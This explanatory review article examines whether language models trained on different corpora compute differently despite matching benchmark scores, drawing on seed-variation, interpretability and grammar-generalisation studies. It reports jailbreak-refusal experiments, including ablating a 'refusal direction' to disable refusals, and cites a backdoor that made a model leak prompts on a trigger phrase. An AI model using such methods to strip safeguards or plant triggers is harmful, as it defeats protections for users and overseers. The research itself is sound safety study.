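# How the Choice of Pretraining Corpus Changes a Language Model's Mechanisms When Benchmark Scores Stay the Same

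## What it means for two models to score alike and compute differently

A language model is a neural network that predicts the next token in a text, where a token is a word or a fragment of one. It learns from a very large body of text, the pretraining corpus, by adjusting its internal numbers, called weights, after each batch of text to give the actual next token a higher probability. Developers then test the model on benchmarks, which are fixed sets of questions with known answers, and report the share it gets right. Two models trained on different corpora can have almost the same score, but this doesn't show whether they reach their answers in the same way, which is much harder to determine.

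### From text to a trained model

Developers build a corpus by choosing sources, removing duplicates, filtering for quality and deciding how much of each source to include. The corpus and these choices together make up the data recipe. *MobileLLM-R2* (2026), on small models meant to run on phones and similar devices, describes a fairly typical recipe. Several of its sources derive from the same web archive, Common Crawl, so deduplication removed 11.6% of the tokens in the pool. The developers also deleted any document that shared 13 consecutive units of text with a benchmark item, because a high score is weak evidence of ability if the model has trained on the test. This removed 2.3 million documents but only 0.4% of the tokens. Other recipes add a classifier that scores documents for quality; the one in *Decouple Searching from Training* (2026) discards about 3% of the English text.

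A training run is one complete pass through pretraining, from the starting weights to the final model. The weights start at random values, and the text is usually in random order. A single number, the seed, fixes these random choices, and changing only the seed produces a different model. Developers save copies of the weights along the way, called checkpoints. Some add a late stage of training on higher-quality text. *Olmo 3* (2025), for example, openly publishes a recipe with a "midtraining" stage of 100 billion tokens. Post-training comes last and covers everything that turns a text predictor into an assistant, such as fine-tuning on example answers and reinforcement learning.

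### Tools for looking inside

Most current language models are transformers, which process text through a stack of layers. Each layer produces a list of numbers for every token, called the token's activations or representation. Components called attention heads move information from earlier tokens to the current one. A mechanism is the internal computation that produces a given behaviour, and a circuit is a small set of components that cause that behaviour.

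A competent model continues "The keys to the cabinet" with "are", not "is". A researcher can train a probe, a simple classifier, to read from the model's activations whether the subject is plural. If the probe succeeds, the activations contain that information, but the model may not use it. *Mechanist* (2026), a catalogue of interpretability methods, therefore separates what a probe can decode from what has causal importance. To test whether the model uses the information, the researcher has to intervene in the computation. Ablation switches a component off. If the model then writes "is", the component mattered. Activation patching replaces an activation with the one the model computes for a different input, such as "The key to the cabinet". Steering shifts the activations along a chosen direction while the model writes.

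### Four kinds of sameness

Suppose two models each answer 80 of 100 questions correctly. The number of questions that only one model answers correctly can range from 0, if they miss the same 20 questions, to 40, if they share no mistakes. In general, if they share *k* mistakes, this number is 2(20 − *k*). Statistically independent errors would overlap on 4 questions on average, so only one model would be correct on an average of 32. The models may also choose different wrong options on questions they both miss, but this adds at most *k* disagreements, so the total never exceeds 40.

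Models with similar benchmark scores can disagree on many individual questions. In *Benchmark Illusion*, Yang and Wang (2026) compared models on MMLU-Pro, a set of 12,032 multiple-choice questions across 14 disciplines. Pairs with comparable accuracy gave different answers on 16% to 66% of the questions. Among models above 60% accuracy, the range was 16% to 38%. The prompts were fixed and the outputs deterministic, so sampling noise does not explain the disagreements. Yang and Wang also had eight models grade the essays from a trial of a school literacy programme, and the programme's estimated effect ranged from 0.19 to 0.35 depending on the grader. But the models differ in size, developer, training recipe and post-training, so we cannot attribute any particular disagreement to the pretraining corpus.

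The same average score is therefore weak evidence that two models give the same answers item by item. In *BERTs of a feather do not generalize together*, McCoy, Min and Linzen (2019) tested whether models that give the same answers also behave the same way on unfamiliar input. They fine-tuned BERT, an early language model from Google, 100 times to judge whether one sentence follows from another. Only the order of the examples and the starting weights of a small classifier on top changed between runs. On ordinary test items, all 100 models scored between 83.6% and 84.8%, and pairs of models agreed on 93.1% of the labels on average.

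The models were then tested out of distribution, on inputs of a kind the training data did not contain. A model fails these items if it relies on word overlap, treating one sentence as following from another because it reuses the same words. "The doctor visited the lawyer" does not imply "The lawyer visited the doctor", and on swaps like this the models' accuracy ranged from 0% to 66%, where guessing gives 50%. Some runs probably relied on word overlap more than others, though test scores alone cannot establish that. The training text was the same for every model, so a researcher who trained one model on each of two corpora and found a gap this large might well have wrongly attributed it to the corpus.

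The last kind of sameness is in internal computation, which can differ between models even when every input has a single right answer. In *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks*, Sun and Toneva (2026) built 600 small transformers from six hand-written algorithms, with 100 variants of each. The models decide whether a list of ten numbers contains each of 1 to 10 exactly once. All score above 96%, but some sort the list and check the result, while others look for duplicates by counting.

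Sun and Toneva developed a way to tell such models apart without first working out how each one works. Their method alters components that don't affect the behaviour, producing a family of models that share one algorithm. It then tests whether an outside model's representations are as similar to the family's as the members' are to each other. On a scale where 1 means indistinguishable, the sorting algorithms averaged 0.43 among themselves and 0.01 against the counting ones. The method also separated two families of real language models, GPT-2 and Pythia, on a task of completing sentences with the right person's name (0.13 between families, 0.73 and 0.92 within them). Those families differ in architecture as well as corpus, so this result again shows that mechanisms can differ, but not that the corpus made them differ.

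Whether two networks perform the same computation can depend on the level at which it is described, so a claim that they use different mechanisms should specify that level. *The Clock and the Pizza* (2023) reported that networks trained on clock-style arithmetic (8 + 6 = 2 on a 12-hour dial) learn two distinct algorithms. Both place numbers around a circle, but the "Clock" adds angles, while the "Pizza" adds the points as vectors. This became the standard example of one task with two mechanisms. In *On the geometry and topology of representations*, Moisescu-Pareja, McCracken and colleagues (2025) re-examined the published networks, studying neurons in groups instead of one by one. In both networks, more than 99% of the variation in such a group lay in two dimensions, and it formed the same disc. They concluded that the two networks run one algorithm. Their method can detect a difference,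 because a network that received its two inputs side by side, rather than mixing them first, formed a different shape.

### Nearly identical outputs, dissimilar representations

Benchmarks record only one answer per question. A finer comparison uses the full probabilities that two models give to every possible next token. Nielsen, Marconato and colleagues (2025), in *When Does Closeness in Distribution Imply Representational Similarity?*, worked out when agreement in these probabilities implies that the models have similar internal representations.

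The proofs cover GPT-style models. The network turns a context *x* into a vector f(*x*) at its last layer, has a vector g(*y*) for each possible next token *y*, and gives *y* a probability proportional to exp(f(*x*)·g(*y*)). The proofs also assume "diversity", which means that the context vectors and the (suitably shifted) token vectors each span all *M* dimensions of the space. GPT-2 has around 50,000 tokens and far fewer dimensions, so it has more than enough token vectors to span the space.

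Under these assumptions, an older theorem shows that if two models give the same probabilities everywhere, then f(*x*) = A f′(*x*) for a single invertible matrix A, and the token vectors change in the opposite way so that every probability stays the same. The matrix only changes the coordinates, so a sound comparison ignores it. If a linear probe can read a property from one model, a suitably transformed probe can read it from the other. Finding that neuron 300 behaves differently in the two models is therefore not enough to show that their mechanisms differ.

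Near-equality is where the trouble starts. The usual measure of how far apart two sets of probabilities lie is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, an average log-ratio of the two models' probabilities, weighted by the first model's. Nielsen and colleagues construct a pair of models as follows:

1. In one model, give all the token vectors the same length ρ and spread them in different directions, with each context vector pointing most nearly at its favoured token.
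2. In the other, shuffle which token has which direction, and move the context vectors along with their tokens. Every context still favours the same token as before.
3. Let ρ grow. The favoured token takes almost all the probability in both models, so the KL divergence shrinks towards zero. The shuffle remains, and no linear map undoes it.

In the simulation, the KL divergence fell from 0.8866 at ρ = 3 to 0.0001 at ρ = 18. Over the same range the mean canonical correlation, which is 1 when one set of vectors is a linear transformation of the other, never rose above 0.001. The models differ in the tiny probabilities they assign to unlikely outputs, and KL divergence gives these almost no weight. When shown a cat, both models put nearly all the probability on "cat", but one might rank "dog" far above "spaceship" and the other might do the reverse.

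Measuring distance between log-probabilities solves this problem, because a drop from one in a million to one in a trillion then counts as large. The 2025 paper defines a "log-likelihood variance" distance, which rescales the two models' log-probabilities and measures how much their difference varies in the worst case over tokens and inputs. If this distance is at most ε, the dissimilarity of the representations is at most 2*M*ε, where *M* is the number of dimensions, so models that are close in this stricter sense do have similar representations. The condition is demanding, because the bound is informative only when ε is below 1/(2*M*), or 0.0005 for a model with 1,000 dimensions.

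Nielsen, Marconato and colleagues (2026), in *Logit Distance Bounds Representational Similarity*, found a simpler distance that also works, the root-mean-square difference between the models' logits (the raw scores before they become probabilities). They also show that KL divergence gives only a weak bound on this distance. If no probability falls below some floor τ, the squared logit distance is at most 4(log τ)²/τ times the KL divergence. With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, τ can be no higher than 1/50,000, so the multiplier is above 23 million.

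The 2025 paper also gives an example from trained rather than constructed networks. Two image classifiers trained with the same recipe had test losses of 1.19 and 1.18 but a canonical correlation of only 0.55. Trucks lie between cars and ships in one classifier and between cars and horses in the other. However, the pair is matched only in loss, since the KL divergence between their outputs was about 1.1. The follow-up trained "student" networks to copy a teacher's probabilities on pictures of birds. The students matched or beat the teacher at naming the class, but probes on them recovered attributes such as crest colour at barely above the chance rate of 1 in 33. Students trained on the teacher's logits kept far more of this attribute structure.

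These are image models, and the theorem proves that dissimilar pairs exist, not that changing the corpus tends to produce them. In synthetic experiments, wider networks were more alike, which gives some reason to expect milder differences in large language models. But the theory covers only the last layer. Two models could produce identical probabilities and still differ in every earlier layer, as a sorting network and a counting network can.

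### A score can move without a new mechanism

Conversely, a difference in scores between corpora doesn't establish that the models work differently. In *The Lexical Imprint of Pre-training Data*, Kim, Chung and colleagues (2026) attribute part of such differences to how common the benchmark's words are in the corpus. They pretrained models of up to 3.36 billion weights from scratch on four web corpora with the same training settings. For each corpus and benchmark, they computed a unigram cross-entropy, −Σ Q(*w*) log P(*w*), where Q(*w*) is a word's share of the benchmark text and P(*w*) is its share of the corpus. This number is low when the benchmark's words are common in the corpus. The calculation ignores word order and doesn't use the trained models.

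Even so, it tracked accuracy on all ten benchmarks tested. FineWeb-Edu, a corpus filtered for educational text, had the lowest cross-entropy and the highest score on science questions, while the older C4 corpus scored highest on two tests of everyday common sense. This is less surprising given how such tests are scored. The software appends each candidate answer to the question and picks the one to which the model assigns the highest probability, which depends partly on which words were common in the model's corpus.

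The corpora also differ in topic and style, so Kim and colleagues varied the vocabulary within a single corpus. They ranked documents by how well their words fitted seven target benchmarks, kept between 20% and 80% of them, and trained models of 1.34 billion weights on 70 billion tokens of each selection, with three seeds. In one corpus, accuracy on the targets rose by about 14 percentage points per bit of cross-entropy removed, while four other benchmarks showed no such trend. With FineWeb-Edu, keeping the best-fitting 20% raised average accuracy on the targets from 59.1% to 61.9%. Accuracy on the other four rose from 42.6% to 43.4%, which is less than the spread between seeds. In the corpus where they removed documents that overlapped with the tests and retrained, 3.40 of the 4.13 points gained remained, so leaked test questions do not explain most of the gain there.

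Better-fitting vocabulary could produce the rise in score, so the rise is not evidence of a new mechanism. The models' mechanisms may have changed as well, since nobody examined their internals. Choosing documents by their words also selects topics and facts, and the measure failed to rank corpora on tests of grammar and arithmetic.

### What a convincing experiment needs

An experiment that traces a difference in mechanism to the pretraining corpus has to meet four conditions.

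1. Only the corpus differs. Architecture, size, amount of text, training settings and post-training all stay fixed. Nadkarni, Elazar and colleagues (2025), in *Rewriting History*, set out a clean way to do this: return to a saved checkpoint, edit chosen documents in the text that came next, retrain from there, and compare the result with the original. They warn that removing large sets of documents also shifts word frequencies and subject matter, so that the experimenter changes more than intended. Small edits can be enough. Bordt and Pawelczyk (2025), in *Train Once, Answer All*, retrained an open model with 1.8% of its 210 billion tokens altered, and its overall performance barely moved, although it had learned to leak its prompts when it met a trigger phrase.

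2. The scores match within run-to-run variation. Models from one recipe with different seeds do not score exactly alike, and the gap between two corpora should be no larger than the gaps between seeds. Models that pass this test are matched models. Applying it takes repeated runs, such as the 45 that van der Wal, Lesci and colleagues (2025), in *PolyPythias*, added to the Pythia family.

3. The internal difference exceeds that same variation. *Start Making Sense(s)* (2025) followed small Pythia models that saw identical text from different starting weights. Their ability to tell apart the senses of ambiguous words developed in much the same way, but the attention heads that mattered most sat in different layers. A head that moves from one layer to another when the corpus changes is therefore poor evidence that the corpus moved it.

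4. An intervention shows that the difference affects behaviour. *Extracting Algorithms in Pre-trained LLMs* (2026) found information about a prediction algorithm in the early layers of language models that later computation simply bypassed. Two models could differ in what a probe reads there and behave identically. The intervention also has to cover varied inputs, because, as *Data-driven Circuit Discovery for Interpretability of Language Models* (2026) reports, a circuit found on one version of a task often fails on another. The most direct test makes the same ablation or patch in both models and checks whether the behaviour breaks in one and survives in the other.

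## How much varies by chance: repeated training runs on 25 corpora

Any difference between models trained on different corpora should be compared with the difference between two training runs on the same corpus. Each repeat requires a full pretraining run, so most of the evidence comes from models with a billion weights or fewer.

### Fifty runs on one corpus

The Pythia models were all trained on the Pile, a 300-billion-token collection of English documents. Van der Wal and colleagues trained nine more models at each of the family's five smallest sizes, from 14 million to 410 million weights. Including the originals, there are ten seeds per size and fifty runs in total. Each new seed changed only the starting weights and how the software packed documents into batches.

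Benchmark scores hardly depended on the seed. Models of one size had similar accuracy in all but two of the fifty runs, although on four of the eight tests every model was guessing, so agreement there means little. Individual answers varied much more. Van der Wal and colleagues measured agreement with Cohen's κ, which allows for matches that happen by chance:

κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

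By the end of training, κ between the original seed and the others was about 0.5. If chance agreement on a four-option test is 25%, two models trained on identical text would pick the same option on about 62.5% of the questions and different options on the other 37.5%.

The team also trained probes for seven properties of text, including parts of speech, names and sentiment. Across seeds, the probes recovered each property about equally well and began to succeed at about the same point in training, so the runs seem to hold much the same information. Probes alone cannot show that the runs also share mechanisms, especially since the team trained separate probes for each run.

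The two exceptions, seeds 3 and 4, were both among the ten largest models. Their training loss spiked, and their final accuracy fell more than two standard deviations from the average for their size. Statistics of the weights, such as their overall size and spread, showed the problem long before the scores did. In the other runs these statistics passed through the same stages in the same order, while the outliers skipped a stage and later fell back to an earlier one. These signs were of limited use as a warning, because reliably predicting the final score required at least 120,000 of the 143,000 training steps. The outliers were trained on the same corpus as the other runs, so a single run like this could be mistaken for an effect of the corpus.

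Agreement between runs also rises and falls during training. Fehlauer, Mahowald and Pimentel (2025), in *Convergence and Divergence of Language Models under Different Random Seeds*, took five of the ten seeds at each size and measured the KL divergence between their next-token probabilities on 4,662 tokens of held-out text. They found four phases:

1. Until about step 16, all the models give nearly equal probability to every token, and little changes.
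2. From step 16 to step 256, the runs become much more alike. They are learning how common each token is, which doesn't depend on context.
3. From step 256 to about step 2,000, the models start to use context, and the runs move sharply apart.
4. After that, the runs slowly come back together. Larger models do this faster, and the smallest end up about as far apart as they began.

The loss fell throughout, so between steps 256 and 2,000 every run got better at predicting the text while the runs grew less alike. They differed most on rare tokens and on content words such as nouns and verbs, and on rare tokens they finished further apart than they had started. Two corpora probably also differ most in their rarer words, so chance variation is largest where one would first look for an effect of the corpus. The exact size of the divergence among the largest models is less certain because the five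 seeds used included seed 3, one of the two outliers.

### Twenty-five recipes, three runs each

Fifty runs on one corpus show how much models can vary by chance. Comparing that variation with the effect of changing the corpus takes repeated runs on many corpora. DataDecide, a suite of models that the Allen Institute for AI released in 2025, made this possible. It covers 25 data recipes built from five groups of source data. Some recipes leave out a source, such as Reddit or computer code; some keep only the documents that a quality classifier ranks highest; and others mix two corpora in different proportions. For each recipe, the suite includes three models that differ only in their seed, each with one billion weights and trained on 100 billion tokens.

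Chang, Kuo and colleagues (October 2026), in *Identically Trained Language Models Break on Different Jailbreaks*, used these models to test whether two runs on the same data refuse the same harmful requests. They began with 75 models whose benchmark scores depend little on the seed. Runs of one recipe have a standard deviation of 0.58 percentage points on the average of ten benchmarks. The difference between two single runs therefore has a standard deviation of √2 × 0.58, or about 0.8 points, so chance could easily produce a one-point gap between single runs on two corpora.

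Each of the 75 models went through the same post-training twice, with seeds that changed only the order of the examples, which gave 25 × 3 × 2 = 150 models. Post-training consisted of supervised fine-tuning on 866,138 examples, about 13% of them safety data, followed by preference optimization. Each of the 150 models then answered each of 3,212 prompts 20 times. Every prompt was a jailbreak, meaning a harmful request presented in a way meant to get past a model's refusals. A classifier called WildGuard labelled each response as a refusal or not. A model's non-refusal rate on a prompt is the share of its coherent responses that were not refusals.

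To see whether two models fail on the same prompts, one can correlate their 3,212 rates. But 20 responses give only a rough estimate of each rate, and this sampling noise would keep even two identical models from correlating perfectly. Chang and colleagues removed it in three steps:

1. They computed the ordinary correlation *r* between the two models' rates.
2. They estimated how well each model agrees with itself. Correlating the rates from its odd-numbered and even-numbered responses gives a value *h*, and 2*h*/(1 + *h*) converts this into a reliability ρ for all 20 responses.
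3. They divided *r* by √(ρₐρᵦ), where ρₐ and ρᵦ are the reliabilities of the two models.

For twelve models built on one recipe, the reliabilities were around 0.945. Models that shared a pretraining run had a raw correlation of 0.930, or 0.930/0.945 = 0.984 after correction. Models from different runs had a raw correlation of 0.767, or 0.81 after correction. To check the method, the team repeated the post-training of all twelve models with the same seeds. The corrected correlation between each repeat and its original was 0.9999 on average, as expected if the correction removes only the noise.

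The table below shows the averages over all 25 recipes. The last column shows the share of prompts that the other model also fails to refuse at least 90% of the time, among those that one model fails to refuse that often.

| What the two models share | Corrected correlation | Shared reliable failures |
|---|---|---|
| Pretraining run | 0.984 | 75.0% |
| Recipe, but not the run | 0.811 | 60.9% |
| Neither | 0.779 | 58.7% |

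The correlation is 0.779 when neither the recipe nor the run is shared, 0.811 when only the recipe is shared, and 0.984 when the run is shared too. Sharing the recipe therefore adds 0.032, and sharing the run adds another 0.173, which is 5.4 times as much (95% interval 4.0 to 7.2). Before the experiment, Chang and colleagues had registered a prediction that the recipe would matter at least as much as the seed. The three correlations fell in the same order for all 25 recipes.

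A correlation of 0.811 is still high, and the runs differ mostly by degree. For an average pair of models from the same recipe, there are only about seven of the 3,212 prompts on which one model fails at least 90% of the time and the other at most 10%.

The effect of the recipe also varies widely around its average. Models trained on C4 correlate at 0.796 with each other and 0.786 with models from other recipes, so that corpus has almost no distinct effect. In contrast, models trained on only the 3% of documents that a classifier rates as most educational correlate at 0.794 with each other but only 0.647 with models from other recipes. This difference of 0.147 is not far below the 0.179 that separates the recipe's own runs from perfect siblings, so such heavy filtering can matter almost as much as a new run. The 5.4-fold ratio describes these 25 recipes on average and is a poor guide to the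 effect of any particular change of corpus.

The recipe's effect is detectable even where it is small. Chang and colleagues tried to identify each model from its pattern of refusals. They matched all 75 models to the right pretraining run by comparing them with models from the other post-training seed. For models from runs they had not used as references, they identified the correct recipe in 24 of 50 cases, compared with two expected from guessing.

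### How often a model fails to refuse

A correlation compares how two models' non-refusal rates vary across prompts and is unaffected by their overall levels. If one model's rate is ten points higher than another's on every prompt, the two correlate perfectly, although the first is clearly less safe. The corpus matters more for the overall level than for the pattern across prompts. The recipe accounts for 49% of the variance in the models' average non-refusal rates, the pretraining run for 32% and the post-training seed for 19%.

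These shares are much less certain than the correlations. The 95% interval for the recipe's share runs from 12% to 70%. When Qwen3Guard replaces WildGuard as the classifier, the shares become 23% for the recipe, 49% for the run and 28% for the post-training seed. The recipe clearly has some effect on how often a model fails to refuse, but it is unclear from these data whether that effect is larger than the run's.

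Corpora are hard to compare because results vary about as much by chance as they do between recipes. The recipes' true averages have a standard deviation of 3.5 percentage points. Single models vary around their recipe's average with a standard deviation of about 3.4 points, which combines 2.7 from the run and 2.1 from the post-training seed (√(2.7² + 2.1²)). Chang and colleagues compared every pair of recipes using every possible choice of one model from each. In 23.4% of these comparisons, the two models' results were in the opposite order to the recipes' averages over all six models. This error rate was 45% when the recipes were less than a point apart and 0.6% when they were at least eight points apart.

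Averaging over three pretraining runs reduces the error from 3.4 points to 2.0. Repeating only the post-training takes less compute but reduces the error less, to 2.9 points with four post-training seeds on a single pretraining run.

When corpora differ more sharply, the gap between their models' scores can clearly exceed this noise on one test but not on another. Vaira, Chavales and Nugues (2026), in *Different Corpora, Different Skills?*, trained small models on either the 1911 *Encyclopaedia Britannica* or BabyLM, a mixture that includes child-directed speech, dialogue and simple Wikipedia articles. They used the same number of words from each and two seeds. On BLiMP, which tests whether a model prefers a grammatical sentence to an ungrammatical one, the BabyLM models scored 6 to 11 points higher in all 20 comparisons. On a test of keeping track of objects as they move between boxes, the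 Britannica models scored higher in 18 of 20, and both exceptions came with the second seed. For example, with models of 705 million weights trained on 37 million words, Britannica led by 13.7 points with the first seed and BabyLM led by 7.4 with the second. Two seeds are too few to measure this variation well, but they do show that the grammar result is much more reliable than the object-tracking result.

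### How far the refusal result reaches

WildGuard's absolute rates are unreliable. Two of the study's authors labelled a sample of responses from the 150 models by hand and agreed with only 53% of WildGuard's non-refusal labels. Correcting for WildGuard's errors lowers the average non-refusal rate from 52.8% to 27.8%.

Such errors could also have produced the main result. Models that share a run write very similar responses, so the classifier may make the same mistakes on both, which would make them look more alike than they are. Chang and colleagues therefore labelled 1,200 responses from four models by hand. On these labels, with only three responses per prompt and no noise correction, models sharing a run correlated at 0.635 and models from different runs at 0.479. This gap of 0.156 is smaller than the 0.203 that WildGuard gives on the same responses. The 95% interval for the hand-labelled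 gap runs from 0.036 to 0.294, so the effect is probably real, but its size is uncertain and the classifier may exaggerate it.

The result also depends on keeping post-training fixed. When the team replaced the safety examples with the same number from other public sources, the gap between models that share a run and models that share only a recipe hardly changed, at 0.178. But two models from the same run correlated at only 0.558 when their safety examples differed, far below the 0.811 for models from different runs with the same safety data. Almost all of the drop came from one source of prompts, and the original safety data included that source's companion training examples. Changing the safety data may therefore alter the pattern of refusals more than a new pretraining run would.

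All the models share one architecture, and the largest have a billion weights. On the one recipe tested at several sizes, the gap was 0.204 at 150 million weights, 0.211 at 300 million and 0.171 at one billion. Chang and colleagues had predicted that the gap would shrink steadily as models grew, but these figures don't establish that. Repeating the experiment on much larger models would take a lot of compute. In an earlier project that trained a 7-billion-weight model ten times, each run took about 15,000 GPU-hours.

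### Running the same seed again

Using the same seed for both corpora does not remove chance variation, because the seed does not fully determine the outcome. GPUs do not always add numbers in the same order, and rounding then changes the last digits of the result. In a short test by Chang and colleagues, runs with the same seed, code and settings differed by a few parts in a million after one step.

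These tiny differences grow. The team repeated one of DataDecide's runs twice in full, with the same starting weights and data order. By the end, the distance between a repeat's weights and the original's was about 94% of the distance between runs with different seeds. After post-training, the average correlation in refusals was 0.844 between models from the three same-seed runs, compared with 0.814 between models from different-seed runs on the same recipe and 0.985 between models that shared a run on that recipe. The seed therefore accounts for (0.844 − 0.814)/(0.985 − 0.814), or about 18%, of the extra correlation from sharing a run. This may not hold generally, since on harmless prompts models from the same-seed runs agreed less than models from different-seed runs.

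The repeats show that a model's starting weights and data order do not determine which prompts it will fail on. Two additional runs tested these factors separately by combining the starting weights of one DataDecide run with the data order of another. The correlation was 0.822 both for pairs that shared only the starting weights and for pairs that shared only the data order, and 0.823 for pairs that shared neither.

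A change of hardware doesn't explain the low agreement either. The original run used a different type of GPU from the two repeats, but the repeats agreed with each other only 0.011 more closely than the first repeat agreed with the original (the 95% interval for this difference includes zero). Models from the same run have similar refusal behavior because they started post-training from the same trained weights.

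Comparing two corpora with one shared seed therefore leaves most of the chance variation in place. Branching both models from the same saved checkpoint, as Nadkarni and colleagues suggest, should remove more of it. The experiment on the last 500 million tokens before instruction tuning uses this method.

### The refusal mechanism in different runs

Correlations between refusals describe only behaviour. Two runs that refuse different prompts might have different refusal mechanisms, or they might share a mechanism but respond differently to particular prompts. Chang and colleagues examined this in twelve models built on the three runs of one recipe.

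The team used a method from earlier work that finds a "refusal direction" in a model's activations. The direction is the difference between the average activations on harmful instructions and on harmless ones, at one layer and one token position. If refusal depends on this direction, ablating it should make the model stop refusing, and it did so in all twelve models. On plainly worded harmful requests, the non-refusal rate rose from 22–30% to 80–98%. Ablating a random direction, which the team tried in three of the models, changed the rate by at most 2.5 percentage points.

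The average cosine between two models' directions was 0.947 when the models shared a run and −0.021 when they did not. A cosine of 1 means the directions are identical, and 0 means they are at right angles. The near-zero average across runs could be due only to a difference in coordinates.

The team therefore fitted a rotation that aligns one run's activations with another's on a separate set of instructions. They used it to map the refusal direction from one model to a second, then ablated the rotated direction in the second model. On average, this had 90% of the effect of ablating the second model's own refusal direction. The effect was close to zero without the rotation and 4% with a rotation fitted to mismatched prompts.

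This is good evidence that the runs refuse in a similar way, through a direction that a rotation can map from one run to another. It doesn't prove that the directions correspond exactly. Some rotated directions were only loosely aligned with any candidate direction in the receiving model (cosine about 0.5) but still had their full effect, while others with a cosine above 0.9 had only 59% to 79% of theirs.

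If the mechanism is similar, the runs may differ in how strongly each prompt activates it. To test this, Chang and colleagues measured how far along the refusal direction each prompt falls in one model, relative to that model's own average and spread. They then steered a model from another run to the same relative position on every prompt, always along its own refusal direction. They measured the effect as

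(*r* after steering − *r* before) / (*r* for models sharing a run − *r* before)

where *r* is the corrected correlation between two models' refusals. A value of 0 means that steering made no difference, and 1 means that the two models became as alike as models that share a run. The average over twelve pairings was 0.49. In the first three, for example, correlations of 0.80 to 0.84 rose to between 0.89 and 0.90. When the team gave the positions to the wrong prompts, the models became less alike than before.

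About half of the difference between two runs' refusals therefore depends on a single number per prompt, and the source of the other half is unknown. These interventions were all within one recipe, so they do not show whether a different corpus would change the mechanism. Some indirect evidence suggests that the mechanism would not change much. In the 24 other recipes too, when a prompt fell further along the refusal direction in one run than in another, the first run tended to refuse it more often. But nobody has rotated a refusal direction from one recipe to another in this set of models.

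In one of the study's control analyses, four of the 75 runs differed from the rest in a way that would be easy to mistake for an effect of the corpus. The team computed another direction, meant to represent how harmful an instruction is, from the activations at the instruction's last token. In 71 runs, a prompt's position along this direction depended almost entirely on which token came last, with that token explaining 97% to 99% of the variance. This may be due to an accident in the example instructions, since 84% of the harmful ones ended in a word, compared with 19% of the harmless ones. In the other four runs, the last token explained only 3% to 5% of the variance, and it is unknown what the direction represents. Those four runs came from four different recipes, and the other two runs of each recipe followed the usual pattern.

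## Training sentences that fit two grammar rules

The refusal patterns in the last section differed mostly in degree between runs. Two models can also score 100% while following different rules. The clearest examples are small transformers that turn English statements into questions.

To turn "My unicorn does move" into a question, English moves the auxiliary verb "does" to the front: "Does my unicorn move?" A longer sentence may have two auxiliaries, as in "My unicorn does move the dogs that do wait". A model could choose between them with either of two rules:

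- The linear rule moves the first auxiliary in the sentence.
- The hierarchical rule moves the auxiliary of the main clause, wherever it stands.

In "My unicorn does move the dogs that do wait", "does" is both the first auxiliary and the main clause's auxiliary, so both rules give "Does my unicorn move the dogs that do wait?" The rules give different questions when a relative clause follows the subject, as in "My unicorn who doesn't sing does move". The first auxiliary is now "doesn't", which is in the relative clause, and the main clause's auxiliary is still "does". The linear rule moves "doesn't" to the front and gives "Doesn't my unicorn who sing does move?", whereas the hierarchical rule moves "does" and gives the correct question, "Does my unicorn who doesn't sing move?"

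Linguists have long argued about how children learn the hierarchical rule. Sentences that could teach it directly make up less than 0.1% of the speech children hear, according to *A Unified Assessment of the Poverty of the Stimulus Argument* (2026), yet children apply it consistently from about four and a half. In 2018 McCoy, Frank and Linzen tested whether neural networks learn it. Every question in their training set and ordinary test set fits both rules, so a model can score 100% with either. A second, out-of-distribution test contains only sentences like the one about the unicorn who doesn't sing, on which the hierarchical rule scores 100% and the linear rule scores 0%. The sentences use four auxiliaries (do, does, don't and doesn't), so guessing the first word of the question scores about 25%.

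### Sentences the model only has to copy

In about half of the training examples, the model reads a statement and repeats it. Copying a statement doesn't reveal which auxiliary a question would move, so a researcher can change these examples without changing how ambiguous the questions in the other half are.

Qin, Saphra and Alvarez-Melis (2024), in *Sometimes I am a Tree*, varied two kinds of statement. In a centre-embedded sentence the relative clause interrupts the main clause ("My unicorn who doesn't sing does move"). In a right-branching sentence it comes at the end ("My unicorn does move the dogs that do wait"). They trained six-layer transformers from scratch, with 50 seeds for each version of the corpus. Every model answered 100% of the familiar questions correctly, but the out-of-distribution results differed sharply:

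| Statements to copy | Typical result on out-of-distribution questions |
|---|---|
| Right-branching only | About 25%, no better than guessing |
| 99% right-branching, 1% centre-embedded | 0%, the linear rule |
| More even mixtures | Large differences between seeds |
| Centre-embedded only | Mostly the hierarchical rule |

Without any centre-embedded statements, none of the 50 seeds learned the hierarchical rule. That result is too uniform to be chance variation between runs, so it is a clear effect of the corpus. Adding just 1% of right-branching statements to an otherwise centre-embedded set made models noticeably less likely to learn the hierarchical rule. Raising the share of centre-embedded statements from 0 to 1% moved models from guessing to the linear rule, so more centre-embedding does not always bring a model closer to correct English.

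Copied statements affect how a language model forms questions because the model learns to predict every word of an example, including the statement. In a right-branching sentence, each auxiliary comes soon after its subject, so looking back a word or two is enough to predict "does" after "unicorn". In a centre-embedded sentence, "does" has to agree with "unicorn" across a clause of varying length, and the model predicts it better if it keeps track of the main clause. It can then use the same information to form questions.

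Ahuja, Balachandran and colleagues (2024), in *Learning Syntax Without Planting Trees*, found evidence for part of this account. They trained transformers on the same examples with five different objectives. Models trained to predict every word averaged about 76% on the out-of-distribution questions. With the other objectives, such as predicting only the question, no model size they tried averaged above 60%. Ahuja and colleagues suggest that a hierarchical grammar is the simplest description of the whole set of sentences, even if the linear rule is simpler for questions alone. Qin and colleagues object that simplicity doesn't explain why models learn the hierarchical rule late, or why models trained on the same text with different random seeds generalize differently.

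The variety of the statements matters as well as their type. Qin and colleagues kept all the statements centre-embedded and changed only the number of distinct sentence structures. With at least 50 structures, models reliably learned the hierarchical rule. With 5 to 20, training was unstable. With fewer than 5, models applied the rule to structures they had seen and to similar ones, and guessed on the rest. Models trained on two corpora with the same share of centre-embedded sentences can therefore generalize differently.

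A second task gave similar results. Models changed past-tense sentences into the present, and could learn to make the verb agree with either its subject or the nearest noun ("The keys to the cabinet are here"). When only 5% of the training sentences were centre-embedded, most seeds did worse than chance on right-branching test sentences. As the share rose to 50%, most seeds came to choose the correct verb in both kinds of sentence.

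### The same corpus, two outcomes

In the mixed corpora, some runs never settled on a rule. Qin and colleagues tested each model every 2,000 training steps and measured its instability as the average change in out-of-distribution accuracy from one checkpoint to the next:

TV = (1/|T|) Σ |Accₜ − Accₜ₋₁|

where T is the set of checkpoints. A run that swings between 20% and 80% at every checkpoint has a value of 0.6, and a run that stays put has 0. Some runs swung widely throughout training, although their training loss and their accuracy on familiar questions were steady. The runs that did settle ended at either 0% or 100%. In an unstable run, two checkpoints a few thousand steps apart can thus treat new sentences quite differently and have the same perfect score.

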